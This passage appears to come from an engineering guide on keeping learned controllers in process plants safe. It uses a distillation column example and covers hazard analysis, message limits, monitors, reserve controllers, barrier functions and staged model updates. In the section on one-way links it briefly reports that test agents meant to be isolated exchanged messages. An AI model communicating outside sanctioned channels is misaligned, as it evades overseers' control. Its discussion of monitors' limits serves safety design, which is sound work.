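Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. From 12:32:00 their output fell by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. At 12:32:57 protection equipment near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation, which had been absorbing another 165 megavars. The grid voltage there was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. Some plants measured voltage on their own side of a transformer, where it could be higher, and many had protection settings that didn't match the rules or the needs of the grid.

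Further disconnections followed 19 seconds later. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total loss at more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds. Automatic systems then cut off customers, as designed, to balance supply and demand. According to Bialek, this also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose again.

The failure therefore spread through interacting controls, but they were only part of the cause. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required. Staff had to reconnect the shunt reactors by hand, which was too slow, and Spain's wide voltage range left little margin before equipment disconnected. The investigators' simulations showed that more reserve reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The investigators also found that the oscillations influenced the conditions before the blackout but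 did not directly cause it. Bialek gives the interaction more weight and names the overlooked link between oscillations and voltage as a direct cause.

The controllers affected each other through the voltage on the wires they shared. The investigators did not list a learning algorithm or a corrupted message among the causes. The column and its neighbours also affect each other through a shared steam main, so a diagram showing only their data links would omit the most important connection. Bialek adds that the causes of many disconnections in Spain are still unknown because there is too little data from small generators.

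### Whether such accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties, because small failures will eventually combine into a large one. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another too fast, and with too little slack, for anyone to intervene. Adding a safety device to such a system also adds another part that can interact with the rest.

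Researchers on "high reliability organisations" objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both of Perrow's properties but very few serious accidents. They credited training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting small errors. Scott Sagan then found a long series of near misses in the history of US nuclear weapons, which suggested that a good record may be partly due to luck. Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's two properties are hard to measure and that few major accidents fit the theory. Many come from known hazards that people neglected.

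The Iberian blackout gives some support to each side. The final cascade was too fast for people to stop, and the load shedding made the voltage problem worse. But Portugal already required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and ENTSO-E considers the remedies technically feasible now. Albustami and Taha also developed a method that calculates whether one disconnection will trigger others. In their simulations, including a model with 2,000 grid nodes, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the time the protection took to act. This was the designers' own test on simulated grids, and the method relies on known control rules or at least known limits on them.

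Perrow's theory is probably best taken as a warning about design. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has criticised it, points out that designers choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is. The column's owners could give the steam system more slack, or connect fewer algorithms to it.

### A hazard analysis for interactions

Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for practitioners. STPA's scope suits Adelard's advice to analyse the whole system around an AI component before the component itself. The method has four steps.

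To **define the purpose** of the analysis, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* gives the example of a chemical reactor, with deaths from toxic exposure as a loss and the release of the chemical as a hazard. For the column, the losses are death or injury and damage to the plant, and the main hazard is pressure above what the vessel can hold. The analysts also draw the system boundary, which has to include the boilers and the other units on the steam main.

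Analysts **model the control structure** by drawing who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Operators set production targets and can switch off either algorithm. The sharing algorithm sets allowances, and the controller moves the steam valve and sends requests. Each has a process model, the picture of the plant that it bases its actions on. The drawing shows that the sharing algorithm's process model includes requests and boiler output but not the column's pressure.

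**Identify unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts consider four ways in which it could lead to the hazard.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing takes the action | The controller doesn't close the valve as the pressure rises |
| The action itself is wrong | The sharing algorithm raises the allowance when the condenser is already at its limit |
| The timing or order is wrong | The sharing algorithm restores full steam before the controller has closed a valve that it opened wide during a shortage |
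| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The controller keeps using a high allowance after conditions have changed |

**Identify loss scenarios.** Finally, analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen, including when every part works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer switched off its thrusters in mid-air because vibration in the legs had produced a touchdown signal. In the column example, the unsafe action in the third row of the table could result from a late message, a misread unit or a retrained controller that reacts more slowly than the old one. Analysts then turn each scenario into a requirement, such as a gradual rise in allowances after a shortage. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps.

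Chemical plants have long used another method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant drawings one section at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "more steam flow", the team would quickly identify a valve that sticks open as a possible cause. They would identify two working algorithms that overreact to each other only if somebody on the team thought of it. A HAZOP team can also apply guide words such as "late" to messages, so the two methods differ only in emphasis.

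Supporters of STPA say it finds everything the traditional methods find and more. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, makes this claim with a diagram of overlapping scenarios but gives no counts. Burton and McDermid argue that two other traditional methods, failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees, are no longer sufficient for complex systems, but they offer reasoning rather than measurements, and their argument doesn't cover HAZOP. Most published comparisons are single case studies, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it. A longer list of scenarios may also contain more trivial ones.

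The column's owners have good reason to use HAZOP for the pipes and valves and STPA for the two algorithms. STPA produces no failure rates, so they would still need the demand rate for their layer of protection analysis.

### Limits on communication

Many of the scenarios lead to limits on what the algorithms may send and how they may react. A fixed message format can require a unit, a time stamp, a version number and a value between 0 and 10 tonnes an hour. The receiver then rejects any message that does not meet these requirements. This would prevent the confusion between tonnes and per cent, but it would not catch a wrong value inside the range.

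A rate limit restricts how fast a value may change. If the allowance can rise by at most 0.2 tonnes an hour each minute, and the controller uses all of it, the pressure rises by at most 0.08 bar a minute from this cause. The pressure would then take more than 12 minutes to rise from 7 bar to the trip setting, which gives an operator time to act. But a rate limit also delays the response, which can make a loop less stable, so engineers have to repeat the stability analysis with the limit in place.

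A time-out tells the receiver when to stop relying on an old message. Suppose the algorithms exchange one message a minute and lose 1 per cent of them at random. A time-out after two missing messages would trigger about 50 times a year, and one after three would trigger about once in two years. Losses on real networks often come in bursts, so three messages in a row would go missing more often than this. A longer time-out causes fewer false alarms, but the receiver may then act on older information.

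The owners also have to decide what happens after a time-out. The controller can reasonably hold the last value for a few minutes and could then move to a low, fixed steam flow. That is safe for one column, but if the network fails and five units each cut their steam by 2 tonnes an hour at once, the boilers produce 10 tonnes an hour too much. The pressure in the steam main rises and pushes more steam through every valve that is still open. The Spanish generators caused a similar problem when they disconnected to protect themselves and raised the voltage for the rest. The units should reduce their steam slowly and at different times, and engineers should test the loss of the whole network as well as the loss of one link.

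A one-way link is stricter, because its hardware can carry data in only one direction. The owners could let the sharing algorithm send allowances based on boiler capacity alone and receive no requests. This would break the message loop but waste some steam. They would have to check that messages have no other route, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that test agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages. The column would still share a steam main with its neighbours, so it needs protection that works whatever the algorithms send.

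## Limiting the harm with independent protection

Protection that works whatever the algorithms send has to assume they will sometimes be wrong. Adelard thinks engineers are very unlikely to build enough confidence in a learned component itself, so the justification for using one has to be mainly about the system around it. For the column, the owners have to show that a bad valve opening won't lead to a burst vessel, which is much easier than showing that the controller never chooses a bad opening.

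### Three claims about failure

Adelard describes three claims that a duty-holder can make, and one system may need different claims for different hazards.

**Failure can be tolerated** only if every output the algorithm could produce is safe. The column doesn't meet this condition for overpressure, but it might for product purity. Operators can send an impure batch to a tank and reprocess it, which costs money but hurts nobody.

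In this approach, the duty-holder accepts that the algorithm could cause a hazard and relies on other components to prevent the harm. Engineers have to identify the ways the algorithm could cause harm, detect each one in time, and have an action ready that makes the plant safe.

**The benefit outweighs the remaining risk.** A robot that spares a worker from radiation is a good candidate, but Adelard also counts the consequences of the robot's failures and of the work needed to recover from them. Suppose a job exposes a worker to one unit of radiation, and a robot doing the job instead gets stuck one time in 20. If freeing the robot exposes somebody to 30 units, the average exposure is 1.5 units a job, which is more than the worker would have received without the robot.

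Adelard doubts that an algorithm with only a small advantage on some inputs could meet this third claim, particularly if nobody can identify all the cases where it fails. The column's controller might notice disturbances early and so reduce demands on the trip. But the owners would need years of records to show that it does, so they should rely on other components to protect against overpressure.

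### What each kind of monitor can detect

A conventional monitor usually can't compute the correct output, so it checks the algorithm's environment, internal state or outputs for signs of trouble.

An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the range the designers intended. The column has no records of operation with cooling water above 24°C, so a monitor could hand over control whenever the water is warmer. That check is simple because temperature is one number, but checking whether a camera image has suitable lighting is much harder. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps and a light sensor.

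Unfamiliar combinations, such as warm water with high feed flow, are harder to detect. Engineers could divide each of three inputs into 10 ranges and check which of the 1,000 combinations appear in the records. This is not feasible with 20 inputs, so researchers have developed statistical methods that estimate whether an input resembles the training data.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detection methods. They all assume that the training data has the same distribution as the data in operation, and that assumption may be what has failed. A detector built from the plant's records also has the same gaps as those records, and improving detection sometimes makes the model's predictions less accurate.

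False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a detector checks the column once a minute, catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar ones. If conditions were unfamiliar for two hours a year, it would raise about 114 correct alarms and more than 5,000 false ones in that year, and operators would soon stop paying attention to them.

A health monitor examines the algorithm's internal state, usually by measuring its confidence. Developers may train the model to report its confidence, or test whether its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Adelard considers any such measure an approximation at best. Nobody should treat it as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation, because it comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt.

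For example, the owners might train five copies of the controller and treat agreement between them as confidence. In the first hot week, all five could agree on too much steam because none had been trained on data from one. High confidence therefore doesn't show that the controller is right, although low confidence is still a good reason to hand over control.

A behaviour monitor checks the algorithm's outputs or their effects, such as the valve opening or the pressure. It only needs to check whether the result stays within the operating envelope, not whether the valve opening was the best choice. Adelard says this envelope should lie inside both the region where the plant is safe and the region where the algorithm is known to work well. The second region is hard to define because a learned model can fail at isolated points inside it.

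Engineers can sometimes check an output before anyone uses it, for instance by modelling a design that an AI has proposed. The AI can then be wrong 99 times out of 100, provided the check identifies the one good design. There is less time for such checks when a controller adjusts a valve every few seconds.

Every monitor is also limited by what it can measure. *Science of Safe AI* names the lack of ground truth during operation as a limit on monitoring. The column's monitor, for example, has only a sensor reading, which may differ from the true pressure. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties depend on hidden physical states or future events. Dirt in the column's condenser is one such hidden state, and a monitor might detect it only after the pressure has begun to rise.

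### A simple controller in reserve

When a monitor detects trouble, a person or another system has to take over. Adelard expects it to be a person in most cases, because a conventional system probably can't do the AI's job. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, a learned controller normally runs the plant, and a simple, verified controller takes over near a safety boundary. This reduces the difficulty because the simple controller only has to keep the plant safe, even if it wastes steam or makes a poor product.

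For the column, the reserve controller could close the steam valve until only a low, fixed flow remains. It has to take over early enough to stop the pressure before it reaches the trip setting of 8 bar. Suppose the pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar a minute. An illustrative calculation of the margin looks like this:

| Reason for the margin | Calculation | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor checks only every half minute | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 bar |
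| The valve's effect arrives half a minute late | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 bar |
| The valve takes a minute to close, and the rise slows steadily to zero | 1 × 0.2 ÷ 2 | 0.1 bar |
| The sensor may read low | Largest expected error | 0.1 bar |

The margins add up to 0.4 bar, so the reserve controller has to take over at 7.6 bar.

That boundary is set for the worst conditions. Zheng and colleagues describe a more flexible method, real-time reachability, which calculates the states the plant could reach from its present one. Every half minute, the program works out the highest pressure that could follow if the learned controller made the worst possible move and the reserve controller then took over. If the result is below 8 bar, the learned controller keeps control for another half minute. On a cool day, when the pressure can rise by only 0.1 bar a minute, the margin shrinks to 0.25 bar and the boundary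 moves to 7.75 bar.

Either way, the boundary works only if the assumptions behind it hold. If the valve sticks and takes three minutes to close, the pressure could reach 8.2 bar even after the reserve controller takes over at 7.6 bar. The trip would then have to act, so it is still needed even when the reserve controller has been verified.

The owners also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it got control back as soon as the pressure fell below 7.6 bar, the two controllers could keep swapping. The owners could instead wait until the pressure has fallen to 7.3 bar and an operator has looked for the cause.

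US Air Force F-16 fighters use a similar arrangement, with the pilot in the role of the learned controller. Since 2014, they have used an automatic system that predicts the aircraft's path and takes over at the last moment if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system rolls the aircraft upright and makes it climb. It has saved several pilots, which shows that a last-moment takeover can work on real equipment, although engineers understand the way an F-16 climbs much better than the way most chemical plants behave.

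### Correcting individual actions

Shielding leaves the learned controller in charge but blocks or changes any action that would take the plant out of its safe region. If the plant has a manageable number of states, engineers can build a shield by working backwards from the unsafe ones. They mark the unsafe states, then mark every state from which no action is guaranteed to avoid a marked one. They repeat the second step until there are no more states to mark. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

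A control barrier function does a similar job for quantities that vary continuously, such as pressure. Suppose the owners want to keep the column below 7.8 bar. The barrier function is the remaining margin, 7.8 minus the pressure, and the rule limits how fast that margin may shrink:

rate of pressure rise ≤ 0.2 × (7.8 − pressure)

At 7 bar, the pressure may rise by up to 0.16 bar a minute. At 7.4 bar the limit is 0.08, and at 7.8 it is zero. A program calculates which steam flows satisfy this rule and applies the one closest to the learned controller's request. The margin below 7.8 bar can shrink at a rate of no more than 20 per cent of its current size per minute, so after t minutes at least e^(−0.2t) of it remains. This fraction is always above zero, so the pressure stays below 7.8 bar.

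The proof requires a good enough model of how steam affects pressure. Steam takes half a minute to affect the pressure, so the program has to apply the rule to a predicted pressure. There must also always be some steam flow that satisfies the rule. There may be none if the cooling water fails, because the hot liquid may keep boiling and raise the pressure even with the valve shut.

Georgia Tech's Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers upload programs to drive small robots, has used barrier functions on real equipment. These functions stop the robots from colliding even when somebody uploads bad code. The robots move on a flat surface and the laboratory tracks their positions, so this is weak evidence that barrier functions would protect a column with delays and a dirty condenser.

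If training does not penalize corrections, a retrained controller may learn to constantly make requests that exceed the limit. To detect this, the owners should record both the steam flow the controller requested and the flow it got.

### Demand rates and shared sensors

All these methods aim to keep the column away from its trip setting. The illustrative figures show why this matters even when the trip is reliable.

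| Situation | Calculation | Overpressure events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.1 × 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Learning raises demands to 0.5 a year | 0.5 × 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Original demand rate, but 5% of demands come from a pressure sensor that the trip shares | 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) | About 0.0055 |

Only the original arrangement meets the tolerable frequency of 0.001 a year. When learning raises the demand rate, the column's frequency rises to 2.5 times that limit even though nobody has changed the trip, so an inspector who examined only the trip would find nothing wrong.

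The owners could compensate by testing the trip more often. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate, the average probability of failure on demand is about half the fault rate multiplied by the time between tests. With 0.01 faults a year and annual tests, that gives the column's 0.005. Testing every four months would reduce the probability to about 0.0017 and the frequency of overpressure to about 0.0008 a year. But tests don't help with a wrong trip setting or a design error, and the owners would be spending money to keep a worse controller.

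A fault in the shared sensor adds more risk. If the sensor sticks at 7 bar while the true pressure rises, the controller keeps adding steam and the trip doesn't act, because both rely on the same normal-looking reading. Every such demand ends in overpressure, which adds 0.005 events a year. Even a trip ten times as reliable would bring the total down only to about 0.0051. To meet the target with the original trip, the owners would have to keep demands from the shared sensor to no more than about 0.5 per cent of all demands.

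The column's trip has its own sensor, but that may not be enough. In a 2025 podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis, its president, Ed Marszal, describes two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe. Both connections can plug together because the same fluid runs past them. Separate pressure sensors on the column could fail in the same way, so the owners should check for plugged connections during maintenance.

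### How much credit a monitor earns

The owners would like to count the monitor and reserve controller as another layer of protection. If these run in the plant's ordinary control system, IEC 61511, the process-industry standard for safety instrumented systems, limits the risk reduction claimed for that layer to at most a factor of 10, even if its measured performance looks better. HSE's *Functional safety* explains that such control systems normally serve to maximise production rather than prevent accidents.

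A factor of 10 would still help. If the learned controller causes 0.5 dangerous pressure rises a year and the reserve controller stops nine in ten, the trip faces 0.05 demands a year. Overpressure then occurs 0.00025 times a year, well within the target.

The layer gets that credit only if it is independent of whatever started the event. Marszal, who sits on a committee that develops the standard, recommends separate sensors, input cards, output cards and output devices, so that the layer and the source of the event share only the control system's processor. A reserve controller that moves the same steam valve as the learned controller helps if the learned controller makes a bad decision, but not if the valve sticks. A second valve in the steam line would solve this. A standby computer that takes over when the main one fails doesn't count as independent either, because the two share parts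 and the main computer's fault may go undetected.

The standard also limits how many protection layers the owners can claim in the control system. If a failure in that system starts the event, they can claim only one, so they would have to choose between the reserve controller and an operator alarm that uses the same system. If something else starts the event, such as a pump failure, they can claim two.

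Marszal defends this limit with fault tree analysis, which calculates how component failures combine. Two layers that share only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of about 100, but three can't reduce it by a factor of 1,000. If each layer fails one time in 10 and the processor fails one time in 1,000, two layers fail together about 11 times in 1,000, close to the expected 10. Three layers fail together about twice in 1,000, double the expected rate, because the processor causes about half the failures.

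Such a layer needs continued management after installation. Even for functions that reduce risk by a factor of 10 or less, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for a clear specification, periodic testing and control of changes, including access to the software. It also calls for independence between control and safety functions wherever reasonably practicable.

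According to a separate Kenexis episode, another clause bars analysts from assuming that an ordinary control system starts a dangerous event less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is 0.088 times a year, which most companies round to 0.1, the column's original demand rate. A company that claims a lower rate has to prove it and may have to design the controller as a safety-critical system of at least SIL 1.

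Marszal considers 0.1 dangerous failures a year very pessimistic for a conventional loop, since a plant with 100 of them would expect about ten a year. But that judgement comes from long experience with conventional controllers. The clause sets a lower limit on the rate owners can assume, and those who use 0.1 for a learned controller are assuming that it fails no more often than a conventional one. They need evidence for this, or they should assume a higher rate.

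### Whether a tight envelope removes the benefit

Limits that make an algorithm safe may also make it pointless. Adelard accepts that allowing only inputs that engineers have already tested would severely limit what it sees as a key benefit of AI, the ability to extrapolate from existing data.

The column's owners can measure how much of the steam saving they would lose before they decide. They could run the learned controller on a simulator, or let it advise operators, and count how often the reserve controller would have taken over. Suppose the learned controller saves 6 per cent of the steam and the reserve controller saves none. The saving falls only to 5.94 per cent if the reserve controller runs the column 1 per cent of the time, but to 3.6 per cent if it does so 40 per cent of the time. In the second case, the owners should ask whether the envelope is too tight or the learned controller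 is unsuited to the column.

The companies at Yokkaichi reported saving steam with limits and interlocks in place, which suggests that a process controller can provide most of its benefit while staying well inside safe limits. If most of the benefit comes from running close to the trip setting, both the objection and the case for the limit are stronger. Owners who want that benefit could use a better model or a faster valve to justify a smaller margin.

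The objection carries more weight for systems that plan long sequences of actions in complicated surroundings. No simple rule can describe all the safe plans, so a monitor may have to block many of them to exclude the unsafe ones. A more capable planner doesn't remove this difficulty, because it can also produce more kinds of plan for engineers to check.

### When stopping isn't safe

A full shutdown isn't always the best safe state. Marszal describes a fired heater, which uses a flame to heat liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a safety system has to be able to put out the flame. But restarting the heater requires clearing out flammable gas and relighting the flame, which can take long enough to disrupt other equipment.

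Many plants therefore add an earlier step. When the flow falls, the control system reduces the flame to a minimum that won't damage the tubes. The safety system waits before it shuts the heater down, because the tubes can usually survive for many minutes without flow. Operators use that time to restore the flow, for example by starting a spare pump. The column could use the same sequence, first reducing the steam to a low flow and then tripping if the pressure keeps rising.

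Some safe states are temporary. Zheng and colleagues list hovering as a possible fallback for a drone, but a drone with ten minutes of battery left has to find somewhere to land within that time. Engineers have to show that each temporary state lasts long enough for the next step to work.

The hardest case is a task that only the AI can do. Adelard points out that the function then depends entirely on the AI, and that operators and conventional monitors may also struggle to detect its mistakes. For example, if a damaged aircraft can stay in the air only with a learned controller, handing over to a simpler one would cause a crash. The duty-holder therefore has to argue that the benefit of using the learned controller outweighs the risk. That argument is reasonable in an emergency that the AI didn't cause, because the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly be lost. It is much weaker if a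 company has chosen to design an aircraft that only the AI can fly.

A plant can become dependent on its AI in the same way. If the learned controller works well, the owners may raise production until the conventional reserve controller can no longer keep the column's pressure safe. The owners should check that the reserve controller can handle every increase in production, and regularly run the column on it to make sure it still works.

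## Approving changes after deployment

Suppose the column's owners have tested the controller, limited what it can do and put it in charge of the steam valve. A year later the condenser is dirtier, the controller is wasting steam, and the engineers could retrain it on the records collected since then. All the safety evidence concerns the old version, so the owners have to decide how much of it would still apply to a retrained one.

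### Why a small change needs a full retest

For static automation, engineers settle this with an impact analysis, which traces the parts of the program that a change affects, and they retest only those. A learned model doesn't divide up like this, because each parameter can affect the output for almost any input. The column's pressure formula is small enough to show the effect:

pressure = 1 + 0.4 × steam + 0.1 × feed + 0.05 × water temperature

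Suppose engineers add records from a hot week and retrain, and the number for water temperature rises from 0.05 to 0.08. The formula must still fit the old records, which average 15°C, so the constant falls from 1 to 0.55. At 25°C the new formula predicts 0.3 bar more than the old one, which is what the engineers wanted. But at 5°C it predicts 0.3 bar less, so in January the controller will allow about 0.75 tonnes an hour of extra steam. An engineer can catch this by comparing four numbers, but a neural network has far too many numbers to compare this way.

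Adelard therefore concludes that changing anything that goes into training, including the data, the algorithm and the training process, is likely to require completely revalidating the model. Even reordering the same training records can significantly change the result. If the owners replace a sensor or buy a different feed, the old training and test data may also no longer represent the plant. Adelard advises operators to think about revalidation while developing the system, because it may be feasible only where they expect very few changes.

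The owners can completely revalidate the model without revalidating the whole column. The trip and the reserve controller haven't changed, so their tests remain valid as long as the assumptions behind them still hold, such as how fast the pressure can rise. But the demand rate on the trip depends on the controller being updated, so the owners have to justify that rate again for each version.

### A controlled update, step by step

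The sequence in the table combines advice from Adelard and the IET guide with the gradual handover at Yokkaichi. The signatures listed there are suggestions. A small site could combine some of the roles, but the person who trained the model shouldn't also approve its tests.

| Step | Who signs | What stops the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the running version and save everything needed to rebuild it | Configuration manager | The saved copy and the running controller give different outputs for the same inputs |
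| 2. Retrain offline | Lead control engineer | The training data include records of unknown origin, or somebody made a change without logging it |
| 3. Rerun the hazard scenarios | Safety engineer who took no part in the training | The new version fails a scenario, or the team finds a hazard that the old analysis doesn't cover |
| 4. Run the new version alongside the old one, without authority | Operations manager | The two versions disagree and nobody can explain why |
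| 5. Practise going back to the old version | Shift supervisor | The return fails, or takes longer than the reserve controller can run the column |
| 6. Grant limited authority | Plant manager and safety engineer | The trip has to act, or the reserve controller takes over too often |
| 7. Extend the authority in stages | Plant manager and safety engineer | The same events as in step 6 |

Anyone on shift should be able to stop the update at any step. Restarting it should require the signatures again, starting from step 2 if the model has to change.

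Freezing means recording the whole system, not just copying one file. In the IET guide, configuration control (tracking exactly what makes up a system) covers hardware, software, data, communications, operating systems, outside code and the tools used to build the AI. For the column, the record also needs the version of the steam-sharing algorithm, since the two work as a pair.

The hazard scenarios in step 3 come from the owners' hazard analyses and from past failures. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes that every confirmed failure become a compulsory scenario when the system next seeks approval. The paper is a company's draft about autonomous robots, and the proposal has not been tested in a trial, but it would take little effort to adopt and is hard to object to. The paper also proposes setting aside a single bad result until a repeat or a check of its origin confirms it, so that one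 faulty sensor can't permanently restrict a system. The column's owners could do the same with their records, but they should stop the update while they check.

The IET guide suggests automated tests that check each new version against the original pass criteria. If each version only had to come close to the one before it, small losses could add up. The owners should also rerun any mathematical proofs about the controller.

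In step 4, the new version receives live readings and calculates valve openings, but the old version still controls the valve. At one decision a minute, the new version makes 43,200 decisions in 30 days. Engineers can't review them all, so they might look only at those where the two versions' valve openings differ by more than 5 percentage points. This step is a good way to find odd behaviour in real conditions at almost no risk.

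Running the new version alongside the old one doesn't show how the new version would control the column, because the column responds only to the old one. If the new version would have opened the valve too far, the resulting pressure change doesn't occur, so its response to that change can't be tested. Its requests don't reach the sharing algorithm either, so a growing oscillation between those two algorithms can't appear. The owners have to look for these problems first in simulation and then under limited authority, where the new version might adjust the steam by up to 5 per cent either side of the old version's choice, on day shifts only.

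The owners could base the stopping rule for that stage on how often the reserve controller takes over, because demands on the trip are too rare to count. Suppose the reserve controller took over twice a month on average with the old version, and the owners decide to stop if it takes over six times in the first month. If takeovers occur at random, a new version that is no worse would reach six only about 1.7 per cent of the time. But a version that doubled the rate would reach six only about 21 per cent of the time, so the owners would usually miss the change. A three-month trial with a limit of 12 takeovers has about the same false alarm rate and would detect a doubling about 54 per cent of the time.

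An update takes more than four months, including one month of parallel running and three months of limited authority, so the owners could manage about two a year.

Owners need to practise returning to the old version because having a saved copy doesn't guarantee that it will still work. The old version may not accept a message format that has since changed, or it may not work with the new version of the algorithm it communicates with. If the owners have replaced the condenser, for example, their evidence about the old controller no longer applies, and they should return to a conventional controller instead.

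### What the tests of one update can show

The hazard scenarios show whether the new version can handle dangers that the owners already know about. The team chose these scenarios for their severity, so they don't give a failure rate. To estimate one, the owners need a second set of scenarios, with upsets in the proportions that occur in the real column.

Suppose the new version passes 500 of these scenarios without a failure. By the 3.0 rule for failure-free tests, the owners can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in no more than 3.0/500, or 0.6 per cent, of such upsets. The acceptable failure rate depends on how often upsets happen. With 50 upsets a year, a rate of 0.6 per cent would cause 0.3 demands a year on the trip, more than the 0.2 that the column can tolerate. To support a figure of 0.2, the new version would have to pass 750 scenarios without a failure.

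Random tests easily miss rare faults. If an update makes the controller fail in one upset out of 1,000, 500 random scenarios have about a 61 per cent chance of including no failures.

Small chances also add up over repeated updates. Suppose each monthly update has a 1 per cent chance of bringing in a dangerous change that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such change in a year is:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 per cent

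Over five years, the chance of at least one dangerous change is about 45 per cent. To keep the yearly chance at 1 per cent, each monthly update could have at most about a 0.08 per cent chance of a dangerous change. The owners couldn't show that with 500 scenarios, so they would have to argue for it from the model's design and limits.

These figures also hold only if each candidate is tested on fresh scenarios. Adelard warns that developers can overfit to the test cases by adjusting a model until it suits the tests rather than the task. Suppose a candidate fails five of the 500 scenarios. The engineers add those five to the training data and retrain, and the next candidate passes all 500. Its failure rate on upsets outside the set may still be 1 per cent. The second result shows that the engineers repaired the five known failures, but it is little evidence that they repaired any others.

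Trying many candidates weakens the test even if nobody studies the failures. A model that fails in 1 per cent of upsets has a 0.7 per cent chance of passing a test of 500 scenarios. If engineers test 50 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 28 per cent.

The owners therefore need a permanent test set of known hazards and past failures, open to everyone, and a fresh set that the safety engineer hides from the developers and uses only once. Monthly updates would use up 6,000 fresh scenarios a year. The column doesn't have that many real upsets, so most scenarios would have to come from a simulator and would contain the simulator's errors.

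### How often to update

Updating as rarely as possible has a drawback, because a fixed model performs worse as the plant changes. Adelard considers AI systems more vulnerable to this drift than conventional software, because they perform best in the conditions that appear most often in their training data. Even a gradual change, such as the ageing of a sensor, can move the plant away from those conditions. Training on a wider range of data slows the decline but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

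Eide and Holt argue that if a system's surroundings change enough, it may need a new approval even though nobody has altered it, because the conditions tested for the old approval no longer match those it operates in. A decision to leave the controller unchanged therefore also needs evidence.

To compare the two risks, suppose that each month since the last update adds 0.01 demands a year on the trip, and that an update removes this increase. Suppose also that one update in 100 introduces a dangerous change, which adds 0.9 demands a year and goes undetected for a year.

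| Updates a year | Demands from ageing | Demands from bad updates | Total, with the original 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.151 |
| 12 | 0.005 | 0.108 | 0.213 |

Two to four updates a year give the lowest average rates. Monthly updates take the rate above the limit of 0.2. With one update a year, the average rate stays within the limit, but ageing alone would take the rate above 0.2 in the last two months.

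The result depends heavily on how long a bad change lasts. If the next update always removed it, bad updates would add only 0.009 demands a year, however often the owners updated. Monthly updates would then be best, with a total of 0.114 demands a year. That might happen if the fault came from chance in one training run. A fault from a gap in the data, such as missing hot days, will probably survive retraining, because the next version learns from mostly the same records. Anyone who argues for frequent updates should have some evidence that they remove faults as well as add them.

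Urgent corrections can't wait the four months that a new version needs. If the owners discover that the controller is dangerous in hot weather, they should switch to the reserve controller or a conventional one in the meantime, even though this wastes steam.

### Approving changes in advance

If a manufacturer needed a new approval for each retraining, it might leave a poor model in use to avoid the paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised a plan along with a device, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application. Other changes may still need a new application.

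A predetermined change control plan has three main parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make; the method it will use to develop, validate and install them; and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025 and follows a December 2024 version.

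The FDA accepted such a plan well before it wrote this guidance. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with the manufacturer's plan for later changes.

A plan for the column might allow engineers to retrain the controller twice a year on new plant records, keeping the same inputs, model size and valve limits. They would use the staged update, with pass criteria fixed in advance. The assessment would describe what could go wrong, such as worse control in cold weather, and which test should reveal it. Adding a sensor, raising the steam limit or sending a new kind of message would fall outside the plan.

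The medical approach may not transfer easily to a plant. A company can often test a new version of image-reading software on thousands of stored images that experts have labelled. But the column's records don't show how the pressure would have responded to different valve openings, so its owners have to rely much more on simulation and cautious trials.

Approving a result also differs from approving a procedure. If a plan limits a setting to between 1 and 2, an assessor can check that whole range before anything changes. Under a plan for engineers to retrain the model and test it, the assessor doesn't know what the new model will do, and is approving the tests instead. Adelard's point about unpredictable changes doesn't rule out the second kind of plan, but it means that the plan is only as good as its tests, which may be poor at detecting rare faults.

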